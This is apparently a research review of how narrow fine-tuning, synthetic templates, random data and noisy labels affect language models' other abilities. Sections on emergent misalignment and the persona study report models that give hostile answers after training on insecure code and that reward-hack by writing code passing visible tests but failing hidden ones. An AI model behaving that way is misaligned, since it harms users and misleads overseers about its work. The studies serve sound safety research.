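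After training on the random-token version, the model's score on these listings rose to 96.4, so it does apply the overlap rule it learned from gibberish to ordinary words. A second test, on matching entries from two bibliographic databases, supports this. Among the pairs that the unmodified model got wrong, a single cut-off in word overlap separated those that fine-tuning fixed from those it didn't (the gap between the two overlap distributions was 1.0, the largest possible). Both tests involve matching, though, where word overlap is a sensible guide.

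If the model followed the rule exactly on BoolQ, it would give almost the same answer to every question. The template requires nearly all of Product A's tokens to reappear in Product B. If the model treats the passage as Product A, a short question can never contain enough of its tokens, so the answer is always "no". If the model treats the question as Product A, most of its words appear in the passage, so the answer is usually "yes". Any real effect of overlap is probably looser, with more shared words making "yes" somewhat more likely.

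One test could separate the explanations without any new training. The program already computes, for each question x,

d(x) = log P("yes" | x) − log P("no" | x)

and the model's answer is "yes" when d(x) is above zero. The explanations predict different changes:

- Shifted preference: d_after(x) = d_before(x) + b
- Word overlap: d_after(x) = d_before(x) + w × (overlap(x) − cut-off)

Suppose d was 1.0 for a question whose answer is "yes" and −0.5 for one whose answer is "no". Shifting both by −1.5 gives −0.5 and −2.0. The model now answers "no" to both, but the "yes" question still has the higher d, so moving the threshold from 0 to −1 makes both answers right again. A researcher could choose the best threshold on half of BoolQ and score the model on the other half. If accuracy returned to about 83%, a shifted preference would explain the loss. If it stayed low, something had changed the order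 of the questions' d values, as overlap would.

One way to test whether the model relies on word overlap is to change the overlap without changing the correct answer. Replacing a question's words with synonyms lowers the overlap, and adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage that repeats the question's words raises it. Many of the model's answers would change if it relies on overlap, but few would if its preference between the answer words has shifted. Until someone runs such a test, contamination is a likely but unproven cause of the BoolQ loss, which appeared only on the benchmark that has the same answer words as the fine-tuning task.

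### Mixing templates

The damage largely disappeared when Narayan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on all four templates together.

| Training data | BoolQ score |
| --- | --- |
| None (unmodified model) | 83.49 |
| Matching template alone | 64.80 |
| Equal mix of four templates | 79.97 |
| Weighted mix, weights set without correct answers | 85.23 |
| Weighted mix, weights set with correct answers | 86.39 |

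The weights came from a simple calculation. They first trained one model on each template and found, or estimated, its average accuracy over the eight benchmarks. The share of template i in the mix is then proportional to

exp(average accuracy of model i / η)

where η sets how strongly the mix favours the better templates. The matching model had the lowest average, 70.1 against 72.1 to 72.4 for the others. With η equal to one accuracy point, for instance, the matching template would supply about 4% of the data instead of 25%.

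This formula follows from assuming that a model trained on a mix scores the weighted average of the single-template models' scores. On BoolQ, the assumption predicts 78.4 for the equal mix, close to the actual 79.97. The equal mix therefore mostly diluted the effect of the harmful template, and still left the model 3.5 points below its starting score.

Dilution can't explain the weighted mixes' scores. An average can't exceed its best component, which scored 83.6, but the mix weighted by correct answers scored 86.4, about three standard errors higher. The other weighted mix beat 83.6 by less than two standard errors. Perhaps training on several tasks at once teaches a model to choose which rule to apply based on the instruction. The weights based on correct answers came from scores on the same eight benchmarks, which inflates the result slightly, though choosing only four numbers leaves little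 room to overfit. The mixes were tested only on those benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the mixed models could still match songs.

### When the shape of a sentence gives away the answer

A model can also learn a rule that nobody meant to teach. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built training data in which a sentence's grammar revealed its topic. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave the sentences for each kind of fact their own fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording vague, writing that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, so that no word hinted at geography.

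They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 such examples, then had them complete facts in several wordings. Each prompt used either the pattern that belonged to that kind of fact or one borrowed from another domain, such as the genre pattern for a country. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' share of correct answers, first with the fact's own pattern and then with the borrowed one.

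| Wording | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words in the same grammar | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase in a different grammar | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

These models' answers depended more on a sentence's grammatical pattern than on its meaning. Swapping in an antonym, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", hardly changed their answers, but putting the same fact into another domain's grammar cut their accuracy by about half. Larger models handled paraphrases better than smaller ones, but they did no better when the grammar came from another domain.

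The scores count only correct completions, so they don't show whether a model that saw a country in the genre pattern replied with a genre, which would be the direct sign of a misapplied rule. High scores in the fact's own pattern may also come partly from memorised pairs. In the data, grammar perfectly predicted the subject, which it never does in ordinary text.

Shaib and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on finished models with existing instruction data. When they put synonyms into prompts for judging the mood of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in the familiar pattern and 0.48 in a borrowed one. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the scores were 0.61 and 0.46. The score of Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger Meta model, did not drop on the tweets and dropped by only 0.03 on the sentences. With antonyms in the tweet prompts, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The shortcut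 exists outside specially built data, but how much a model relies on it varies with the model and the task.

### Taught facts that turn up everywhere

Narrow training can also make a model bring up its new material where it is not relevant. The post *Narrow finetuning is different* describes models fine-tuned on synthetic documents that all assert the same false fact. The models sometimes mentioned the fact in conversations only loosely related to it. Two interpretability researchers translated the vectors from the models' middle layers into words and found that these always reflected the false facts, even before any question on the subject. When the training data also contained generic text, the models still treated the fact as true, but it was less prominent. The post calls the analysis ad hoc and unpublished, and gives no figures.

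*Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* compares a base model with its fine-tuned version as both read the same unrelated text. The average difference between their internal vectors on the first few tokens reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding that difference to a model's vectors makes it write text similar in style and subject to the fine-tuning data. The trace is weaker when the training data includes unrelated chats or when the fine-tuning set is smaller.

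A constant bias of this kind is an easy way to lower the loss. If every training document is about one invented event, making words about that event more likely on every input improves the predictions every time. Mixing in unrelated text changes that, because the same bias makes predictions on that text worse. The same post argues that the unrelated data has to be present from the start, since otherwise the first training step pushes the model towards the bias.

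### From a narrow habit to general conduct

Some narrow datasets change a model's behaviour in almost any conversation. Awasthi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names began to write like someone from the nineteenth century, even on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call weird generalisation. A better documented case involves harmful behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of their free-form test questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The rate was about 50% with the stronger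 GPT-4.1, while the unmodified GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Since the code was the same, practice at writing flawed code can't explain the harm. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. A simpler explanation is that a model already writes insecure code on request, so those examples leave little for training to change.

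The spread also depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, even models trained on insecure code that had seemed unaffected gave more misaligned answers. They also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences, full of numbers like 666, that a model had written under instructions to be evil. This model was most misaligned when the test questions copied the layout of the sequences.

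The same data can cause both format specialisation and contamination. Betley and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without chat training and fine-tuned it on the coding sets. It then answered every question with code, so they could measure its behaviour only by placing the questions inside a small web application, where code is a suitable reply. In that setting, it gave misaligned answers at a high rate.

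### Why a general rule can be easier to learn than a conditional one

A narrow dataset contains only cases where the learned rule is right. If the dataset is about product matching, for example, "say yes if the two texts share many words" and "say yes if the two texts share many words and the task is product matching" give the same answer on every example. Both rules have the same loss, so the model learns whichever requires the smaller change to its weights.

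A model with two adjustable weights shows why the general rule often wins. One weight, b, shifts the output towards the new behaviour on every input. The other, c, acts only through a signal of strength a that marks the narrow task and is zero elsewhere. Fine-tuning has to produce a total shift of 1 on the narrow task:

b + a × c = 1

Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights b and c in the ratio 1 to a and stops at b = 1/(1 + a²) and c = a/(1 + a²). The output on all other inputs shifts by b, which is how much of the behaviour spreads. The behaviour would stay within its task only if b = 0 and c = 1/a.

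| Strength of the signal, a | Share of the behaviour that spreads | Squared weight change needed to confine it, relative to what training finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 3 | 10% | 1.1 times |

The conditional solution exists in every row of the table, but nothing in plain training favors it. Judging by the table, training could be led to it by adding other inputs on which the output must not change, or by making the signal stronger. Both methods work in experiments on real models.

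Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The trained behaviours included mentioning goblins in replies to all sorts of requests, and reward hacking, here writing code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. They then repeated the training with added inputs that had no system prompt, using either a KL penalty that held the model to its original answers on those inputs or replay of those answers. Each cell gives the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt, followed by the average rate under other prompts, in per cent.

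| Model and behaviour | Plain training | With KL penalty | With replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 / 39.4 | 61.0 / 4.5 | 62.7 / 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 / 69.5 | 74.2 / 10.7 | 85.1 / 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 / 50.5 | 64.0 / 6.1 | 64.7 / 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9 / 87.1 | 86.7 / 24.5 | 86.7 / 25.0 |

The models learned the behaviour about as well as before, sometimes better, and mostly kept it to its prompt, so they had been able to learn the conditional rule all along. This is the best direct evidence that behaviours spread because the training objective doesn't constrain what the model does on other inputs. That lack of constraint may also explain why mixing in other templates helped on BoolQ. Betley and colleagues quote a consistent result from another team, in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least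 75% of the examples were insecure code.

How far a learned behaviour spreads also depends on how strongly the training prompt affects the model. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. They first measured how far each prompt moved the base model's internal vectors from their positions with no system prompt. The farther a prompt moved them, the more the learned behaviour stayed with that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They then reduced this distance by training the Qwen model to answer under an unusual prompt as it would with no system prompt. Behaviours taught under that prompt afterwards spread more widely. For one prompt, the gap in reward hacking between the training prompt and the others fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

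Strange prompts during training can also reduce emergent misalignment. The post *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* describes training models on misaligned chats with odd system prompts. The models misbehaved on the subject of the training data or when the odd prompt was present, and much less elsewhere. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that researchers can accidentally tie a behaviour to a fixed system prompt, special formatting or a repeated phrase in the training data, so the behaviour looks narrower than it is in tests without that pattern.

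Zhao and colleagues also tested which tokens a spreading behaviour depends on. Every chat prompt contains the same few tokens that open the assistant's turn, so a behaviour tied to them can spread to every conversation. These tokens correspond to weight b in the sketch, and the system prompt corresponds to the signal. At one layer of a fine-tuned model, the researchers replaced the internal vectors at chosen tokens with the ones the original model computes on the same input. If the behaviour became rarer, it had depended on those tokens. In models whose behaviour had spread, replacing the vectors at the assistant's opening tokens removed more of the behaviour than replacing those at the system prompt. In models whose behaviour had stayed narrow, the reverse was true. The biggest effects were in the middle layers.

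They read this as evidence of a default persona underneath all the others. But shared tokens alone would be enough to explain the measurements, and the link with spreading is a correlation across models, each tested under its own training prompt. The matching template ends with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", which many BoolQ prompts also contain. Those labels could have carried the "yes" or "no" habit in the same way, but Narayan and colleagues did not check this.

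Changing the usual training settings doesn't seem to steer a model towards the conditional rule. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice, or on flattering replies, and varied the learning rate, the weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights), the LoRA rank, the length of training and the amount of data. They compared how often a model misbehaved on the training subject (p_in) with how often it did on another subject (p_out), and found

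Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For each pair of subjects, most models and settings fell close to one line. A lower learning rate or a shorter run reduced the spread mostly because the model learned less, which moved it down the line without changing the slope β.

For unsafe advice, the slope depended on which layers were trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice and tested them on do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. If α is −1 in both cases and a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of the medical questions, these slopes predict unsafe answers to about 36% and 26% of the do-it-yourself questions. Training the later layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects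 for unsafe advice. For flattery, the choice of layers made no difference, and the models flattered about as often on new subjects as on the one they were trained on.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for the narrow solution more directly. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a run that reached an equally low training loss but behaved better in general. They found no strong example. Fine-tuning also moved the model's internal vectors in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions, as one would expect if most of the change were general.

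Researchers disagree about how stable these broad changes are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment with narrow data, then seemed to reverse it almost at once with a few examples of good behavior. Most of this quick recovery depended on response length, which differed between the datasets. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The models may have tied their behavior to the length of their answers.

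## What training on data without a rule does

A model can't learn a rule from data that has none, so this training gives it no new rule to misapply. The training still changes the weights, because the model can lower its loss by learning how often each token occurs in the answers and what form the answers take. If the examples are repeated, it can also memorize them.

### The floor on the loss

Suppose a program draws every answer token afresh from a vocabulary of V equally likely tokens. If the model gives token t the probability q(t), its average loss per token is

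average loss = −(1/V) Σ log q(t) ≥ log V

The two sides are equal only when q(t) = 1/V for every token. Favouring some tokens lowers a model's loss on those tokens but raises its loss on the others by more in total. For Mistral-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the floor is log 32,000, or about 10.4 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms).

An unmodified model starts above this floor because it gives higher probability to words that would make sense, so training first flattens its predictions. The average gradient on the raw score for token t is q(t) − 1/V, which is zero once the predictions are flat. The model then has nothing left to learn, and later steps go in random directions. In the one-weight sketch, random steps at a low learning rate do little harm to other tasks. This fits the small changes on PIQA and TyDiQA after Narayan and colleagues' rule-free training, if their data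 was new at every step.

The floor on the loss is lower when there are fewer possible answers. If a coin toss decides between "yes" and "no", the floor is log 2, or 0.69. If only a quarter of the answers are "yes", the floor is 0.56, and a model reaches it by giving "yes" a probability of 25% after every prompt. Such a model has learned the answer format and how often each answer occurs, as mT5 did in its first steps on RTE, and it may then answer other tasks the same way.

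When training repeats the same examples, a model can memorise them and predict each token with near certainty. Its loss on them can then fall close to zero, below the lowest possible loss on unseen data. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) measured this on artificial sequences for which that limit is known. Every model's training loss fell far below it, so every model had memorised its training sequences.

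Random data makes memorising easy to detect. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) compared how well small transformers compressed sequences from their training data and new sequences. For random bits, the two sets of results hardly overlapped. For ordinary text, they overlapped much more, because a model that has learned the patterns of a language can also compress sentences it has never seen.

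### Memorising one random string

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on about the narrowest dataset possible, a single random string. In most runs the string had 1,024 tokens, each drawn independently from an alphabet of 2 to 26 letters. The models trained on it for 100 steps, one per epoch.

Pythia-1B, an open research model, and Phi-2.7B, a small Microsoft model, went through two phases. In the guessing phase, which lasted about eight epochs, they learned which letters the strings contained and spread their predictions evenly over them. Accuracy rose to the level of random guessing and stayed there. In the memorising phase, they learned the letter at each position, taking the positions in no particular order, until they could reproduce most strings in full.

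Llama2-13B skipped the guessing phase because it could work out the alphabet from about 100 tokens of the string without any training. When the alphabet consisted of tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, it went through the guessing phase like the other models.

The models memorised strings drawn from 26 letters faster than strings drawn from two, even though the 26-letter strings were harder to guess. Speicher and colleagues suggest that the few tokens before a position identify it better in a more varied string. Storage capacity can't have been a problem, because even a 26-letter string contains only about 4,800 bits.

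They also measured each model's loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, before and after the model memorised a string. In a second set of runs, they mixed the string with WikiText passages, placing it either as one sequence in a batch of up to 64 or inside a longer passage. The passages changed at every step, while the string stayed the same.

| Model | Loss before | After the string alone | After the string mixed with WikiText |
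| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.45 |
| Llama2-13B | 2.4 | just under 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Phi-2.7B | 2.4 | 15 to 30 | 2.35 |

A rise of 0.2 means that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average, which is a small drop after 100 steps of training on gibberish. Phi's loss, however, is higher than the 10.8 it would get by giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens, so after memorising the string it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. It may have predicted letters from the string's alphabet everywhere, which would be an extreme form of format specialisation, but Speicher and colleagues didn't report its predictions.

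The difference may come from the learning rate rather than the kind of model. Speicher and colleagues chose the learning rate at which each model memorised fastest, and for Phi that was 0.00005, five times the rate for the other two. In the one-weight sketch, multiplying the learning rate by five over the same number of steps makes the harm to other tasks 25 times as large. They didn't run Phi at the lower rate, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the learning rate.

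Adding ordinary text, a method similar to replay, prevented the damage in all three models. They still memorised the string, though more slowly. But the added text came from the same collection as the test text, so the drop in loss below its starting value shows that the models learned WikiText, not that their other abilities survived.

When Pythia-1B was trained on a series of random strings for 50 epochs each, it forgot earlier strings as it memorised later ones. But it also got better at memorising. It needed 29 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on its first 26-letter string and only eight after learning 15 others, and it forgot strings more slowly. So training on random data can teach a model something general, in this case how to memorise more random data.

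### Real questions with random answers

*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2024) used ordinary-language data without a rule to test whether training on random answers can erase a skill. The question matters to developers who want to remove dangerous abilities from a model.

One study turned 21 tasks into two-option questions and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the correct answers to one task. It then continued training on the same questions, choosing each target at random from the two options and redrawing the targets every epoch. The model therefore had no fixed set of wrong answers to memorise and could lower its loss only by giving both options equal probability. The test compared the options' probabilities, so format errors did not affect the results.

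The models' answers to the training questions became nearly random. The table shows accuracy on new questions from the same task, where guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Random answers to 100 questions | Random answers to 1,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 77% | 50% |
| ARC-Challenge | 66% | 50% |
| RTE | 57% | 50% |
| PIQA | 71% | 69% |
| ARC-Easy | 84% | 86% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84% | 76% |

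The model lost almost all its ability on some tasks, while on others it got worse only on the questions it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of examples makes little difference. That holds for PIQA and ARC-Easy, but on BoolQ the larger set lowered accuracy from 77% to chance. The 50% scores are partly a result of the method, because training stopped as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%. A run whose accuracy fluctuated would have stopped at one of its low points.

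Difficulty didn't consistently predict which tasks the model would lose the ability to do, although it kept ARC-Easy and lost the harder ARC-Challenge. Two other properties predicted the losses better, but only weakly. Models tended to lose tasks on which they had been less confident of the right answer, and tasks whose questions produced internal vectors similar to one another. The second pattern makes sense if one weight change can push the answers to many similar questions towards even odds, while more varied questions would need many separate changes.

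Training on random answers to one task also made the model worse at other tasks. After training on science questions with random answers, the model still answered new science questions accurately but began to guess on entailment questions, such as those in RTE. How much accuracy fell on a task depended mostly on the task itself and much less on which task had supplied the random answers. On many tasks, accuracy fell more after training on another task's random answers than after training on the task's own. Random answers to commonsense questions did the most damage to other tasks, and the model's ability to answer commonsense questions was among the hardest to erase.

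Part of this damage may be an artefact of the measure, which compares the final score with the score after fine-tuning on correct answers. If that reference model had learned the tested task and the other model never had, the measure would count the missing improvement as forgetting. This would not as easily explain why the model answered science questions accurately but gave random answers on entailment, unless it had been poor at entailment from the start.

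Training on random answers changed how the models used their knowledge but left most of that knowledge in place. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vectors in the fifth-to-last layer to judge whether an answer was right. The probe did about as well after the random training as before, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become guesses. Jain and colleagues found the same with their letter-counting models.

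### Wrong labels compared with right ones

If a model gets worse after training on wrong answers, the cause may be the errors, or any training on that dataset may have had the same effect. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B on Amazon reviews labelled with one to five stars, once with the real labels and once with deliberately wrong ones. They then tested it on reviews from the online shop Flipkart, film reviews from IMDB, and school maths problems from GSM8K.

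| Model | Flipkart | IMDB | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 63.55% | 51.45% | 9.78% |
| Amazon reviews, right labels | 15.85% | 48.65% | 3.34% |
| Amazon reviews, wrong labels | 16.75% | 48.80% | 4.02% |

The model trained on wrong labels did no worse on other tasks than the model trained on right ones, and its small advantages are within sampling error. Both did far worse than the base model on Flipkart and GSM8K, so the fine-tuning must have harmed other tasks mainly through something other than the labels.

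This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the same paper's main comparison, a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 39.95% on Flipkart, 69.05% on IMDB and 12.97% on GSM8K, beating the base model on two of the three tests. The right-label model in the label test did much worse, and Krishna and colleagues don't explain why. It was already at chance on IMDB and almost at zero in maths, so wrong labels could do little further damage. The researchers also describe the reviews only as deliberately mislabelled. Random errors would make the data rule-free, but a fixed swap, such as one star for five, would still be a rule.

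Wrong labels make a model worse at the task it is fine-tuned on. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted between 20% and 40% of the training examples for three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. Some runs replaced the right answer with a wrong one, while others added typing or grammar mistakes to the input without changing the answer. Wrong answers did the most damage, especially on the review task. The table gives accuracy on reviews, with a last row calculated from the share of flipped labels.

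| | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |
| Loss saved by learning the real rule, in nats | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Even with 40% of the labels flipped, the data still contains the rule. The best prediction gives the true label a probability of 60%, and a model that does this still picks the right answer every time. But learning the rule barely lowers the loss, from 0.693 for a model that ignores the review and gives each label 50% to 0.673 for one that has learned the rule perfectly. Memorising each review with its label would lower the loss far more, if training repeats the reviews often enough. This may be why accuracy holds up at first and then falls steeply.

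Typing and grammar mistakes in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point in every run. On questions about a passage, Llama-2-7B scored 85.7 with clean data, 52.2 with 30% wrong answers and 73.9 with 40%, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as some of the effects. All these scores come from the task the models were trained on, so they don't show how the wrong answers affected unrelated tasks.

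### What makes noise harmless

The contrast between noise in the answers and noise in the inputs also appears in broader training. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions of 122,806 varied examples, but kept the answers correct. In most versions, they altered about a quarter of the words.

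After LoRA training on a dataset in which every instruction was damaged, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score stayed at 74.3% and its GSM8K score went from 79.9% to 80.0%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 65.8% to 66.0% on MMLU and from 56.3% to 58.4% on GSM8K. Training on the undamaged instructions gave almost the same scores, so the noise had little effect. A model can often infer the task from the rest of the example, and the correct answers still reward it for doing so. Because the dataset covers many tasks, these results are weak evidence about noise in a dataset for one narrow task.

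Random text can even take up part of the answer without doing harm. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate how natural a conversation sounds and to explain the rating. They then replaced the explanations with random words. Averaged over their seven test sets, the squared error of the ratings was

- 0.0179 with no explanations,
- 0.0168 with random dictionary words,
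- 0.0154 with a random mix of words from the real explanations,
- 0.0124 with the real explanations.

Every rating still followed from its conversation, so the training data still had a rule. The model trained for only one epoch, so it had no chance to memorise the random words. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words discourage overfitting. The benefit of dictionary words was small, and on three of the seven test sets, training with them worked about as well as training without explanations or slightly worse. Words from the real explanations helped more, probably because they contain some information about what makes a conversation sound natural. The tests covered only the rating task.

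The effect of noise also depends on whether it appears in contexts that resemble the model's other tasks. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pretrained models with GPT-2's size and design on web text, replacing part of it with random tokens. Loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when 5% of the data was random and by about 1% when 20% was. Their explanation is that a run of random tokens never occurs at the start of a real sentence, so the model can learn to give all tokens about the same probability after gibberish and predict normally after text, with little interference between the two.

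This could explain why Narayan and colleagues' rule-free training ruined song matching but hardly changed results on PIQA and TyDiQA, if their data copied only the layout of the song-matching test. Zhang and colleagues trained on random answers to ordinary questions in ordinary language, which are much harder for a model to distinguish from other tasks, and the harm spread. None of these experiments varied only the context, and Ru and colleagues' models also had at least 80% real text to learn from throughout.

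Errors that follow a consistent rule can be harder for a model to filter out than random ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. He measured how much probability the model gave to the right solution compared with all the wrong ones that the error generator could produce. A model that only copies the frequencies in its data would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%, so it had partly filtered them out, but smaller models showed no preference for the right solution. When the errors came from a consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Training does not favour the true rule if the false one predicts the data equally well.

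Training on contradictory answers doesn't necessarily destroy an ability either. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems written under two incompatible conventions and varied the order of the examples. The training loss is lowest when the model splits its probability between the two conventions, just as it is lowest at even odds for Zhang and colleagues' random targets. Depending on the order, the share of answers in one convention ranged from 4% to 87%, while the combined accuracy under both conventions stayed within about 10%. On a benchmark that accepts only one convention, the model's score would fall sharply after some orders and hardly at all after others, although it could solve about as many problems in every case.

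Chen then added a marker to each prompt to show which convention applied. The order of the examples stopped mattering, and the model reached 87.5% of the best score available from using both conventions. With the marker, the answers again followed a rule, because the input determined them.

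## When a synthetic rule helps other tasks, and when it costs them

In the three-way comparison, learning a rule from random tokens did not measurably harm performance on PIQA or TyDiQA, but it lowered Mistral-7B's BoolQ score by almost 19 points. Three benchmarks and one template are too few to show whether synthetic data that contains a rule is safe for a model's other abilities. Studies of other generated data, such as logic problems, compass questions and puzzles, found effects on unrelated tasks ranging from small gains to losses as large as the one on BoolQ.

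### From random tokens to real words

Besides the matching rule, Narayan and colleagues tested whether Mistral-7B could apply two other templates' rules to ordinary words. They kept the text of real questions and used the rule to build the answers. One prompt starts with a PIQA sentence about boiling butter and offers two lists of words, one of which contains "butter", "boil" and "ready". The model can answer by noticing the shared words, without knowing how to cook. After fine-tuning on random tokens, its score on such prompts rose from 4.4% to 32.6%. On real documents it rose only from 1.6% to 7.6%, compared with a 30-point gain on real song listings.

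The rule carries over unevenly. A score of 32.6% on two-option questions is worse than guessing, so the model probably still often wrote something that matched neither option. On documents it almost never followed the exact rule, which is to copy the question's words plus the three tokens on either side. Yet the document template nearly doubled GPT-Neo-1.3B's score on the ordinary TyDiQA questions, from 21.8 to 41.9. The gain probably came from something looser, such as a habit of copying the answer out of the document.

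As they had with bibliographic entries, Narayan and colleagues compared the PIQA and TyDiQA questions that fine-tuning fixed with those it didn't. The gap in how well the two groups fit the template's rule was 0.87 for PIQA and 0.62 for TyDiQA, out of a possible 1.0, and both gaps are statistically significant. This is decent evidence that the rules are responsible for the improvements, but the comparison leaves out every question the model got right before fine-tuning, so it would miss any BoolQ question where the overlap rule turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

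One template, unrelated to overlap, produced "poems" in which each line was random tokens with the topic word inserted and a rhyming word at the end. Narayan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on these for 500 steps, then asked for four-line poems rhyming ABAB on 30 topics, with two examples in the prompt. The share with the right rhyme scheme rose from 20% to 60%, against 50% for GPT-4. If there was one poem per topic, that is 18 poems against 15, so the lead over GPT-4 means little. The sample poems are in fluent English, so the model had picked up the rhyme scheme without the gibberish, perhaps helped by the two examples.

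Such transfer needs a model that can already read English. Narayan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Pythia-1B saved throughout its pretraining, using the templates for PIQA, song matching, WinoGrande and SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. The early versions gained almost nothing. After some point in pretraining, the templates began to help, and the gains grew with further pretraining. A template can't supply knowledge of English, so it can only help a model use what it already knows. The test also doesn't rule out that later versions simply learn any new task faster.

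### Eight benchmarks after training on four templates

The weighted mix of four templates, which repaired the damage on BoolQ, also raised Mistral-7B's average over all eight benchmarks from 71.76 to 73.25. Llama-2-7B's average went from 67.61 to 68.55 with a mix of the same templates. If the scores before and after are independent, the first gain is about two and a half times its standard error and the second about one and a half times. The change in points on each benchmark was:

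| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | +3.71 | +2.19 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.66 | +1.79 |
| LAMBADA | +2.64 | +3.18 |
| BoolQ | +1.74 | +1.46 |
| WinoGrande | +0.39 | +0.16 |
| PIQA | +0.27 | −0.55 |
| HellaSwag | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.40 | −0.80 |

Four benchmarks account for nearly all of the gain, and the other four hardly changed. Practice at copying may explain the rise on LAMBADA, because the missing last word of a LAMBADA passage usually appears earlier in the passage, and in three of the four templates the answer is copied from the prompt. Models trained on one of those three templates gained 3.0 to 3.7 points on LAMBADA, while the model trained on the matching template, whose answers are "yes" and "no", lost 1.0. The gains on the two ARC science tests are harder to explain by copying, because the matching template produced them too.

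Narayan and colleagues also report scores for the same models fine-tuned on broad instruction datasets. Mistral-7B averaged 73.06 after OpenHermes and 70.22 after Capybara. The template mix scored higher than both, but its 0.19 lead over OpenHermes is far too small to count. Flan, a large collection of ordinary language tasks, hurt Llama-2-7B more than the gibberish mix did. After Flan, the model's average dropped to 62.48, and its HellaSwag score alone fell by 19 points.

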